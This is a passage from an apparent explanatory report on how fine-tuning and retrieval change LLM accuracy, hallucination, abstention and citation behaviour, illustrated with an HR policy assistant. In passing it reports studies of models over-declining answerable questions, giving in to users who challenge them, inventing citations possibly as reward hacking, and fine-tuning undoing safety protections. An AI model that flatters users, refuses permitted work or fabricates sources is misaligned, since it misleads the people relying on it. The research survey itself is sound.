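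The method also worked less well on long documents. With 265 texts of about 5,000 tokens each and 350 times as much synthetic text, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose only from 39% to 57%.

A model may make only limited use of a fact it can recite. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught models pairs of linked facts, for example that a certain gene is active in embryos and that a certain drug targets that gene. The models could recall at least 97% of the single facts. But they correctly answered only 5% to 18% of questions that required going from one fact to the other, such as which drug targets genes active in embryos. They got 77% to 98% right when asked what two things had in common, probably because the answer was one they had already memorised.

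The facts were in the weights, but the model often couldn't retrieve them when it needed them. When the researchers copied its internal representation of the subject from one layer to another, accuracy on the linked questions rose two- to sixfold. Asking the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason step by step raised its score from 12% to 39%. Today's larger models often reason at length before answering, so they may have less trouble than the models tested, which had at most 8 billion parameters.

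A handbook contains many links like this. A fine-tuned assistant might correctly say that unpaid leave doesn't count as service and that the bonus requires a year of service, but still give the wrong answer to an employee who has taken unpaid leave and asks about the bonus. Tang and colleagues' method reached 87% on questions that combine several articles, but the model had scored 61% before any training, and the rewrites may have put the related facts side by side.

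Putting knowledge in the weights can still be useful, because a search sometimes returns the wrong passages or misses the right ones. *DKL* (2026) starts from this problem, but also warns that continued pretraining makes an assistant worse at following instructions. It instead trains the base model, the version from before instruction training, and merges the result into the assistant's weights. For a deployer, the best candidates for this training are documents that rarely change and that people mostly ask direct questions about, which rules out leave policies because they change too often.

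### The belief that fine-tuning is a removable filter

Other people underestimate fine-tuning, picturing it as a thin layer on top of a model that stays the same underneath. In 2023, researchers proposed a moderate form of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets most of its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, while later training mainly teaches it a style or format. Gekhman and colleagues agree that knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, but they conclude that fine-tuning teaches more than a format. Training on maybe-known facts instead of highly known ones raised accuracy on other maybe-known facts from 60% to 70%, even though the format was identical.

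Lin uses DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, as an example of what people can and can't remove. In the official app, software outside the model interrupts or overwrites answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Anyone who runs the weights on their own computers avoids that software, but part of the censorship is in the weights. Independent groups have reduced it by fine-tuning the model again or by editing particular weights, and some reported that the model's other abilities largely survived. So some effects of fine-tuning can be reversed, but this takes further training or editing, and someone then has to test the result.

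It's hard to say how many deployers believe in the removable filter. Lin looked for the belief in publishers' AI policies and didn't find it. Deployers who do hold it will probably test only whether fine-tuning achieved its purpose. Kaplan and colleagues show why that is risky. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 15,000 ordinary examples of instructions and responses. Its win rate rose from 39% to 51% in a standard comparison of response quality judged by another model, but its accuracy on factual questions ended 7 points below its peak and about 3 points below where it had started. A team that tested only response quality would have seen the improvement and missed the loss of accuracy.

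Fine-tuning can also change a model's safety behaviour. *FineTuneBench* (2024), a test of commercial fine-tuning services, cites earlier studies in which fine-tuning risked undoing the protections a developer had trained into a model. Lin advises comparing the model before and after fine-tuning with the same external filters, because a change in the filters can hide a change in the model.

### How these mistakes show up in use

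Most of these experiments used small models and short questions, so their percentages won't apply to a policy assistant, but the same kinds of failure will probably occur.

Suppose the company fine-tunes a model on its policies without adding a search. The first tests may go well, especially if the team asks direct questions in the handbook's own words. Then parental leave goes up to 16 weeks, and the assistant still answers 12. With RAG, somebody could delete the old handbook from the folder, but the fine-tuned model has the old figure in its weights, and it keeps no record of retrieved passages to show where an answer came from. Employees whose questions involve two rules will also get wrong answers more often than the first tests suggested.

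A related mistake is to skip source checks because a system is "trained on our data". A vendor may use that phrase for a model fine-tuned on the company's documents, for one fine-tuned on a few hundred sample answers to get the tone right, or for an ordinary model connected to a search tool. Only the first gives any reason to expect the company's rules to be in the weights, and even that model may not recall them reliably. Its errors are hard to notice because the answers use the company's own vocabulary and format. Hopp points out that a RAG system can show the passages it used, so a reader can check whether a figure appears in them. A fine-tuned model without retrieval can't do this, and an error may go unnoticed until payroll rejects somebody's leave. The deployer should ask the vendor what the training consisted of and whether the system can show the page an answer came from. If it can't,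 staff will have to look up the rule themselves before acting on an answer where a mistake would be serious.

If the company doesn't retest the assistant on other topics after an update, it can miss errors there. For example, it might fine-tune the assistant on new travel rules and test it thoroughly, but only on travel. A month later, the assistant gives the wrong notice period, which it used to get right, and nobody connects the error with the travel update.

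A fixed set of test questions, most of them unrelated to the update, would reveal the larger losses. With 100 questions, a fall from 93% to 78% is easy to see, but a fall of 3 points could be chance, so the team should also check which answers changed from right to wrong. It should keep the search settings and filters the same for both runs, or it won't know whether the fine-tuning caused the change.

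## Testing the belief that retrieval stops a model making things up

Retrieval makes an assistant easier to update and check, and usually makes its answers more accurate. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) showed this in *FreshLLMs* with FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that never change, facts that change over several years, and facts that change within a year. Other questions in the set rest on false premises, such as one asking in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he didn't play. In April 2023, GPT-4 alone answered 28.6% of 500 questions correctly. With ten pieces of evidence from Google Search in its input, it answered 75.6% correctly. Any answer containing a false or outdated statement was counted as wrong.

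GPT-4 is obsolete now, but its results show that higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the model makes less up. Without search, it refused to answer 60% of the questions about fast-changing facts, so part of the improvement came from answering questions it had refused before. Search also removed errors. The share of questions on which GPT-4 got the main point right but failed the strict standard fell from 17.8% to 2.2%. Even with search, it failed on 41% of the questions about fast-changing facts.

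So a deployer who expects retrieval to reduce errors is right. Three stronger beliefs are easy to confuse with that one:

- The system can only say what is in the documents. In fact, nothing in the basic procedure blocks a statement that no document supports.
- A real link proves the claim next to it. It proves only that the page exists.
- Trusted documents make trusted answers. Good documents remove one cause of error, but the search can still return the wrong page and the model can still misread the right one. Legal research tools that search real cases make both mistakes.

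### One question and seven ways to get it wrong

Suppose an employee joined the company on 1 January, took two months of unpaid leave in the spring, and asks in December whether they will get the year-end bonus. The bonus policy requires twelve months of service, and the leave policy says that unpaid leave doesn't count as service. The employee will have ten months, so the correct answer is no.

| What goes wrong | What the employee might see | What would catch it |
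|---|---|---|
| The search misses the leave policy, or nobody has put it in the folder | "Yes, you will have twelve months of service", with a link to the bonus policy | Checking whether the retrieved passages include a rule on unpaid leave |
| The search returns last year's leave policy, which did count unpaid leave | "Yes, unpaid leave counts as service", with a link to the old policy | Checking the date of the linked document |
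| The search returns only a page on how to apply for unpaid leave | "Yes, unpaid leave doesn't affect your bonus", with a link to that page | Looking for the rule on the linked page |
| The search returns both the old and the new leave policy | Either answer, with no mention that the policies disagree | Reading all the retrieved passages, including those without a citation |
| The model follows a rule that is common at other companies | "Yes, you need only six months of service", with a link to the bonus policy | Comparing the figure with the linked page |
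| The model has both rules but combines them wrongly | Both rules, stated correctly, and then "so you qualify" | Working out the answer from the rules |
| The model attaches the wrong source | The correct answer, with a link to the travel policy | Reading the linked page |

An employee who checks only that the link works will notice none of these problems.

### Missing and insufficient passages

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested models on questions about the video game Minecraft, using pages from its wiki as the documents. For questions the wiki could answer, the search put the intended passage among its five results 91% of the time. The bonus question needs two passages, and a search that found each one 91% of the time, independently, would find both 83% of the time.

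A failed search usually still returns passages on related subjects, which can look like enough to answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call retrieved text sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, a passage stating that Ali lives in Paris is relevant but insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The text doesn't have to be true, so an outdated handbook can be sufficient.

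The researchers used a model to judge whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer questions from three public collections. Its judgments matched human labels in 93% of 115 test cases. The text was insufficient for 55% of the questions in one collection of multi-step questions. When the text was insufficient, all four models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

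However, the best models of the time also answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient text correctly, through lucky guesses, partial clues and knowledge from training. A system that blocked every answer without sufficient text would therefore lose many correct answers. The loss would probably be smaller for a policy assistant, because a model is unlikely to have learned a company's private rules in pretraining.

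Retrieval also made these models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Thakur and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They wrote 300 questions about additions to Minecraft that were too recent to appear in their copy of the wiki, and checked whether models might have learned the answers in training. They tested 27 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations. In 38 of these, a single search made the model significantly more likely to respond that it lacked the answer.

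The two results are compatible. Joren and colleagues counted abstentions across all questions, including those that the documents answered, where retrieval is partly meant to reduce abstention. Thakur and colleagues counted only questions that the model shouldn't have been able to answer from either the documents or its training. Related passages may have made it easier to detect that the answer was missing. For example, when asked how many armor points copper horse armor provides, Gemma 4 31B responded that the passages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor, and gave no number.

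Qwen3 32B was given passages from the same search but answered that copper horse armor isn't a recognized item and would provide 0 points, when the correct answer is 4. A policy assistant could likewise tell an employee that a new benefit doesn't exist. Buying a newer or larger model may not help, since neither size nor release date was significantly associated with how often models indicated that information was missing.

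### Telling the model to abstain

A deployer can instruct the model to say when the retrieved passages don't contain the answer. According to a summary in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), this works well for small models when the evidence is missing but not when it is misleading. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) creates misleading evidence by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. An outdated leave policy is misleading in much the same way, and no instruction will help the model reject it if nothing in the input shows that it is out of date.

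Dates can show a model which evidence is newest. Vu and colleagues dated each piece of evidence and placed the newest last. In a version with only short text snippets, sorting by date gave 74.8% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for a random order. The gain is small, and removing old policies from the folder would be more reliable.

Strict instructions can also make models decline too often. Thakur and colleagues found that telling models to use only the supplied text made them decline many questions they could have answered. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), even a large open model, Qwen3-235B, declined 12% of the questions it had enough information to answer, and smaller models tended to decline more. A policy assistant that does this often will send employees back to the help desk even though the answer is in the files.

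Sometimes an assistant should answer one part of a question and decline another. If the search finds only the bonus policy, the assistant should state the twelve-month rule and add that it found nothing on whether unpaid leave counts. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* tests such questions and points out that earlier benchmarks score just one answer per question. A deployer's own tests should include some questions that the documents only partly answer.

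### Conflicting documents

Company folders often contain several versions of the same rule. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) simulates this with bundles of workplace documents in which one is correct and the others are outdated, false or irrelevant.

Models handle some types of conflict between sources better than others. With a plain prompt, the model in *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) scored 78.4 when sources agreed, 74.2 when some were outdated or wrong, and only 36.2 when they contained different opinions. Two methods designed around these types of conflict raised the lowest score to about 70. The assistant therefore needs instructions to use the newer version when it finds two versions of a rule, and to report both interpretations when two managers interpret the rule differently.

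### Documents against parametric knowledge

Documents can also contradict what the model learned in training, and studies disagree about what happens then. Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* that models often ignore good evidence. They split 4,500 general and medical questions into about 35,000 sub-questions. Three small or older models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 8B, answered each sub-question in three ways: with only the retrieved passages, with the passages and their own knowledge, and without any passages.

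The researchers labelled the evidence "overridden" if a model failed with the passages alone but succeeded in one of the other two ways. They applied this label to 28.4% of the medical sub-questions and 42.3% of the general ones, and attributed only 7.0% and 5.8%, respectively, to a failed search.

These figures probably exaggerate how often models ignore evidence. A model restricted to the passages will also fail if they don't contain the answer. In the paper's example, the question is which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl later won the Heisman Trophy, an American football award. The model declined to answer from the passages, then correctly named Billy Vessels when it could use its own knowledge. For one of the two sub-questions, the explanation given is that the evidence was insufficient, but the label is still "overridden".

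The search failure rate on medical sub-questions was 20.6% for Gemini and 0.1% for Llama, although all three models received passages from the same search and should have had equal rates. The labels must therefore partly reflect how each model responds when it is unsure.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested the conflict more directly, on newer models. Each of 450 factual questions followed a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models first answered from memory and then saw the false sentence as a new source, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Models were less likely to give the false answer when the fact was well known.

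The wording of the prompt mattered even more. The five models in the study followed the document almost every time when told to rely only on it, but between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge. Jeripity Venkata also explains why two earlier studies disagreed. In one, models kept the answer they had learned in training about 47% of the time, but the researchers had only swapped names in existing passages, so the rest of the text still fitted the original name. In the other, the false passages were fluent and consistent, and models followed them about 96% of the time.

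A model can follow a blunt sentence right before the question more easily than one line in a long policy, so a real assistant may follow its documents less closely. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text affects models' answers least on facts that change over time or are in dispute. The legal minimum for parental leave is such a fact, and a model may well have learned an old figure for it. The company's own rules are mostly not in the weights, so for those an outdated document is probably the greater danger, because a model that reliably repeats the new leave policy will repeat an old one just as reliably.

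### Misreading the right text

Even when the text contained enough information to answer the question, the models that Joren and colleagues tested usually answered wrongly more often than they abstained. Some of these answers were marked wrong only because the source disagreed with the answer key. In others, the model had the necessary facts but failed to combine them or made an arithmetic mistake. In many cases the researchers couldn't identify the cause.

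GPT-4 with search showed a similar weakness on FreshQA questions that need several steps. Search raised its accuracy on single-step questions from 27.2% to 81.3%, but only from 25.9% to 66.7% on multi-step ones. Missing passages and faulty reasoning could both have contributed. This is another reason to test single-step and multi-step questions separately.

Retrieved text can lead a model away from a correct answer. In one example, Elchafei and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini about the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier. Without any documents, the model gave the expected answer, Serb. When it used both the retrieved documents and its own knowledge, it answered Bosnian.

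These errors are hard to catch by checking citations one at a time. In the bonus example, the sentence about twelve months matches the bonus policy and the sentence about unpaid leave matches the leave policy. Only the conclusion is wrong, and no page states it. To catch the error, someone has to work out the answer from the two rules and compare it with the assistant's.

### Wrong citations and citations added afterwards

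*EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long trial of an assistant at Bloomberg, the financial information company. Fifty-five employees in operations, legal, support and other roles asked it about 4,000 questions. The assistant sometimes invented web addresses, and at other times linked to a real document that didn't contain the statement it was cited for. Even when it chose the right document, employees could struggle to find the relevant lines in a long text.

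The researchers then compared ways of preventing this on about 500 of the questions, using two open models. When they simply asked for citations, 31% of the smaller model's answers and 18% of the larger model's contained a link to a page that the search hadn't returned. Asking for a citation after every sentence raised these shares to 54% and 23%, so a deployer who demands more citations can get more false ones.

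To fix this, they added a check by ordinary software. A model first copies out relevant passages, and the software looks for the same five-word sequences in the source document. It keeps passages that match well, corrects links that point to the wrong document and drops text it can't find anywhere. In a second call, the model writes the answer from what remains. In the test, this removed all links to pages outside the search results. But the check can't detect outdated documents, such as last year's leave policy, or conclusions that don't follow from the document.

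A cited page can also support a statement without being the source of it. A model that learned the capital of Germany in training may cite a page about Berlin only because the page agrees with its answer. The reader would see the same sentence and link if the answer had come from the page.

Wallat and colleagues looked for such citations by planting a phrase from an answer in another document. They tested Command R+, a model built for RAG, on real search questions with five Wikipedia passages each. Their 57% figure is for altered documents that had seemed relevant but that the first answer hadn't cited. The rate was 55% for documents the first answer had cited for something else, and 12% for random ones.

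The 55% figure is hard to interpret without a comparison run. When Khan and Bhuyan repeated this variant, they found that the altered document would have appeared somewhere in the answer anyway, because the first answer had already cited it. They also note that once the phrase is in the document, a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

A company can test its own assistant by removing the cited passage and asking the question again. If the answer stays the same, it may have come from another passage or from the model's weights. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) turns this test into a formal score. The test is useful for correcting errors, because deleting the cited page may not change the answer. The team should also ask the vendor how the system creates citations. Some systems write the answer first and then search separately for supporting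 documents, so their citations can't show where the answer came from.

### What repeated search repairs

An agent that can search again can fix some of these problems. *SoK*, a survey of such systems (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), points out that a single search depends entirely on the original question, which may not contain the words needed to find every relevant document. The employee's question might retrieve only the bonus policy. After reading that the bonus requires twelve months of service, an agent can search for how the company counts service and find the leave policy.

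The measured gains are modest. *The Deterministic Horizon* compares a single search with Search-R1, a model trained to search repeatedly. Search-R1 raised the score from 64.1 to 67.8 on one set of multi-step questions and from 42.7 to 48.4 on another.

Searching repeatedly can also undo some of the benefit of searching once. In a second test, Thakur and colleagues had each model assess whether its passages were sufficient and, if not, run up to two more rounds of search. Average accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%, but in 30 of the 40 configurations, the models became significantly less likely to abstain when they lacked an answer. Retrieving ten passages at once instead of five had a similar effect. Extra related text may make a model more likely to answer, even if none of it contains the missing fact.

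Other errors pass from one step to the next. If the agent's first search returns the old leave policy, it may conclude that unpaid leave counts as service and then search for the size of the bonus. The final answer could give the correct amount and cite the current bonus policy, with no sign of the mistake in the first step. To catch it, someone has to read a log of every search and the passages it returned, starting from the beginning.

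Training a model to search doesn't seem to improve its citations either. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents, including Search-R1, whose training rewarded correct final answers. None was significantly better than the original model at keeping its citations when the researchers planted a phrase elsewhere, and one was slightly worse. All the models received the same fixed passages, so the result might differ when agents run their own searches. A company that adds repeated search to its assistant should retest it, as it would after any other update, and include questions its files can't answer.

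## Testing beliefs about when and why models hallucinate

A deployer who knows what fine-tuning and retrieval can do still has to predict when the remaining errors will occur and who will catch them. People commonly believe that hallucination is rare and the next model will fix it, that an expert will notice it, that a confident or detailed answer is more likely to be right, and that asking "are you sure?" checks the answer. Each of these beliefs is partly true. Other people believe that models invent things everywhere, which is just as poorly calibrated.

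### "The next model will fix it"

Newer and larger models get more facts right. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that larger models can recall less-cited research papers. But gains on well-known topics level off, and each step towards rarer facts takes disproportionately more capacity. A better average score is therefore weak evidence that a model knows very rare facts, such as a company's leave policy.

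Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why rare facts cause errors and why later training doesn't remove them. They begin with sorting statements into valid and false ones, which is an easier task than writing. Half the statements come from the training text, assumed to contain no errors, and half are false statements picked at random. A language model can sort them because it gives every statement a probability. It accepts a statement if that probability is above a threshold of 1 divided by the number of possible false statements.

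A model that sorts badly must also write errors. Every false statement it accepts has a probability above the threshold, so if it accepts 10% of all false statements, more than 10% of what it writes will consist of them. Rejected valid statements add to the errors too. Pretraining makes the model give low-probability statements, as a group, about the same share of its output as they have in the training text, and when there are far more false statements than valid ones, most of that share goes to false ones. This gives a lower bound:

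error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (valid statements ÷ false statements) − miscalibration

Miscalibration here is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it. Pretraining tends to make this difference small. The middle term is also small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that misclassifies 10% of birthday statements will therefore get at least roughly 20% wrong when it writes them.

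Sorting is easy when statements follow a pattern, as in spelling, and hard when they don't, as with birthdays. For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training text gives birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then about 20% of further birthday questions of the same kind will concern people whose birthday the text never gave. A pretrained model should get at least about 20% of these questions wrong. It will rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because the text gives it many times.

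Developers could then train the model to abstain when it is unsure, but most tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article for general readers, compares two of the company's older models on a test of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table show scores calculated from the article's figures under two scoring rules.

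| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty for errors | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, one point off per error | −4 | −51 |

The usual scoring ranks o4-mini slightly higher, although it made almost three times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each question how many points a wrong answer loses. If the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure, a wrong answer should lose nine points. A model that is 80% sure would then average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, so it should abstain. At 95% it would average 0.5 points and should answer.

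### Later tests and objections

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the claim about rare facts with very simple models, which predict each item only from the one before. They trained the models on 10,000 statements about films and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This supports the link between rare facts and hallucination, but the error rate also depends on how the models are trained. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy.

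Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) support the part about scoring in *TruthRL*. They trained a small Llama model with retrieval, using two kinds of reward. When abstaining was penalized as much as a wrong answer, the model almost stopped abstaining and got 60.3% of the questions right and 39.5% wrong. When abstaining carried no penalty, it got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong. The loss of right answers was larger on a set of difficult multi-step questions, where they fell from 26.1% to 15.0% while wrong answers fell from 73.7% to 15.9%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that a moderate reward for abstaining reduced errors without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

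The evidence on invented citations is less clear. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open models at different stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in pretrained models to 56.7% after further training. Asking for citations also raised it sharply in the further-trained models. Training that rewarded answers for looking well sourced could explain these results. But Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be largest where the incentive to invent a source was strongest, and it wasn't. The models may instead have been following the instruction to give sources, so Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven.

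Another objection is that many errors don't come from missing facts. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had 95% to 98% of the tested facts in their weights, but failed to recall 26% to 34% when answering directly. Reasoning before answering reduced this to 11% or 12%. Hu and colleagues also found errors that have little to do with stored facts. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. On 500 such everyday questions, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

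Researchers also disagree about what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 argument avoids this problem because it works for any set of statements one chooses to call errors.

### Errors above zero can still be rare

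Some people conclude from mathematical proofs that hallucination will always be a serious problem. One such proof shows that for some possible set of correct answers, every language model will be wrong on infinitely many inputs. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept this but show that the proof doesn't establish how often errors occur. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, but hardly anyone asks one. A model could fail on all of them and still be right almost every time someone uses it.

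They prove that with enough good training data and a suitable method, the probability of an error can be made as close to zero as one likes. The proof doesn't show that any existing model has enough data, and it wouldn't help with a question about a leave policy that changed yesterday. Kalai and colleagues likewise limit their claim of inevitability to pretrained models. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid errors by responding "I don't know" to everything else, though it would be little use for most questions.

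A deployer who expects the next model to remove errors may put off designing checks, or drop them after an upgrade. One who thinks errors must stay frequent may keep checks even after tests show that they catch almost no errors. Both should rerun their company's own test questions on the new model. These should include questions that the company's files can't answer, even if the model uses retrieval, because a model trained to guess may still guess when the search finds nothing.

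### "An expert will notice"

Experts recognise errors that conflict with what they know. A personnel manager would immediately question an answer that parental leave lasts 16 months. But 12 weeks is plausible, and a manager who worked under the old policy may remember it as correct.

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) surveyed medical professionals and researchers in several countries about their experiences with hallucinations. Such a survey can show that clinicians come across errors, but not how many they miss. A doctor who reads ten false statements and notices six can report only six, and may believe they caught them all.

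Kim and colleagues also had physicians mark errors in models' responses to published case reports. In one response, a model wrongly listed an irregular pulse among a patient's findings in the emergency department. This finding is common, so even a cardiologist might accept it without looking at the record. The physicians had the case in front of them, so the exercise shows that experts can find errors when they have the source, but not that they would notice the same errors by reading the response alone.

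A convincing wrong answer can also make a reader's judgment worse. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Si and colleagues (2024), who found that help from a language model made people better at verifying claims, except when the model was convincingly wrong, in which case it made them worse.

There is little direct evidence on how many errors experts miss. Still, a deployer shouldn't count a specialist's reading of every answer as a check unless the specialist has the source and the time to open it. A better test is to plant a few known errors among real answers, some absurd and some plausible, and count how many of each kind the specialist finds.

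### "It sounds sure, and it gives details"

A model's probabilities contain information about whether it is right. *CalibraRL* (2026), a study of RAG, found that accuracy tended to rise with a model's confidence. But confidence and accuracy differed by about 32 points on average, mostly because the model was overconfident, and many wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8. Readers usually see only the wording, which can be equally firm whether the probability is high or low.

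Steyvers and colleagues studied what readers infer from the wording of a model's explanations. They recruited 301 people in the United States and gave each of them 40 questions with a model's answers. Of these people, 122 saw the model's ordinary explanations, and the other 179 saw explanations written in three lengths and made to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

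The wording strongly affected how likely people thought an answer was to be right. Longer explanations also raised their confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, people rated the right answer higher about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

On the multiple-choice questions, people could also give their own answer, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of the model's confidence, which made the set unusually hard. The models got only 50% to 63% right, so people may overestimate accuracy less on ordinary questions.

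Wording can help if it reflects the model's probabilities. The researchers looked at only the ratings where the wording happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer the model had given a low probability. People's confidence in these cases was closer to the models' actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers didn't improve, though, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell them the right one.

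Details are a poor sign that a model's answer is accurate, because some tests favour specific guesses. If a test gives a point only for the exact date, "30 September" might score but "sometime in autumn" can't. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, all three gave a title, a year and a university, but none got the title or year right.

The belief affects decisions before anyone reads a particular answer. A deployer comparing two assistants may choose the one that gives longer answers. They may also instruct an assistant to sound confident because staff complained about hedging, or tell staff to check only the answers that sound doubtful. If the wording doesn't follow the model's probabilities, those may not be the answers that most need checking.

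### "Are you sure?"

Asking a model about its own answer can produce useful information. To measure GPT-4o's confidence in its short answers, Steyvers and colleagues showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability the model assigned to "true". That probability was a much better guide to whether the answer was correct than people's own estimates. But an employee who types "are you sure?" sees only the model's written reply, not the probability.

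A model that changes its answer when challenged may be giving in to the user rather than correcting an error. Developers often train models on people's ratings of responses, and people tend to prefer responses that agree with them. Müller and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that five deployed assistants systematically tended to agree with users. Müller and colleagues give this tendency as a reason to measure how models respond to correction, but did not test for it themselves.

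Challenging an assistant's answers can lower its accuracy even if it changes wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. Suppose an assistant gets 90 of 100 answers right and, when challenged, changes 60% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. It will change 6 wrong answers and 27 right ones. Even if it corrects all 6 wrong answers, only 69 answers will now be right. The answers it keeps are only slightly more likely to be right than before, with 63 of 67 right, or 94%.

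Asking the same question again in a new conversation avoids the pressure to agree. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates, which showed that it was guessing. Wei and colleagues found that taking the most common of several answers reduced errors in a small model before any extra training. But repetition can't expose an error that the model makes every time. If the search always returns the old handbook, the policy assistant may answer "12 weeks" in all five conversations.

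A company that writes "ask the assistant to confirm" into its procedures may believe it has a check when it only has a second answer from the same system. An employee can check the answer by opening the current policy and seeing whether the figure is 12 or 16.

### "It makes everything up"

Current results don't support the belief that language models are useless for factual work, which people may form after reading about invented court cases. Even without documents, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall only 11% or 12% of the facts in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* when they could reason first. Hu and colleagues designed their questions to mislead models, but the best configuration they tested chose the wrong scientist in just 2.5% of cases. A model can also do well on facts it never learned if its input contains the right passage.

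Errors are also partly predictable, since they are more common with rare facts, missing documents and questions that combine several rules. Suppose a personnel manager who believes errors are everywhere expects the policy assistant to be right half the time. If it gets 98% of single-document lookups right, the calibration gap is 50 − 98 = −48 points. If it gets 70% right on questions that combine documents, the gap there is −20 points.

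If the manager bans the assistant, staff lose 490 correct answers for every 500 lookups. If the manager has someone check every answer instead, that person will find about one error in every 50 lookups, but one in every three or four answers that combine documents. A manager who thinks all answers are equally likely to be wrong has no reason to check the combined ones first.

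## Comparing the beliefs with measured error rates

A manager who guesses that half of an assistant's answers are wrong, or that almost none are, could replace the guess with a published error rate. But published rates for systems that answer from documents range from under 1% to over 90%, partly because some systems are much better than others and partly because researchers count different things, ask questions of different difficulty and use different judges. A deployer who overlooks these differences in method can find a figure to support almost any belief.

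### Answers, claims and citations

An error rate can be per answer, per claim or per citation. Suppose the policy assistant summarizes the leave rules in 20 claims, and one is wrong. The error rate for that summary is 5% per claim and 100% per answer.

If every claim has the same chance p of being wrong, and one error doesn't make another more likely, then for a text of n claims:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

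At an error rate of 5% per claim, a 20-claim report has about a 64% chance of containing at least one error. At 1% per claim, the chance is 18% for 20 claims and 63% for 100. A deployer who wants only 5% of 20-claim reports to contain an error needs a rate of about 0.26% per claim.

Real errors often come in groups, because one outdated page can make five claims wrong at once, so the same number of wrong claims falls in fewer answers. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) give both kinds of rate in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, so their results can be used to test the formula. They analysed eight RAG systems' answers to 317 questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and Luxembourg's civil code. They counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or didn't support it. The table shows three results for systems that used a keyword search.

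| Model and legal text | Claims per answer | Claims hallucinated | Answers affected, by the formula | Answers affected, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, civil code | 7.5 | 1.2% | 9% | 8.3% |
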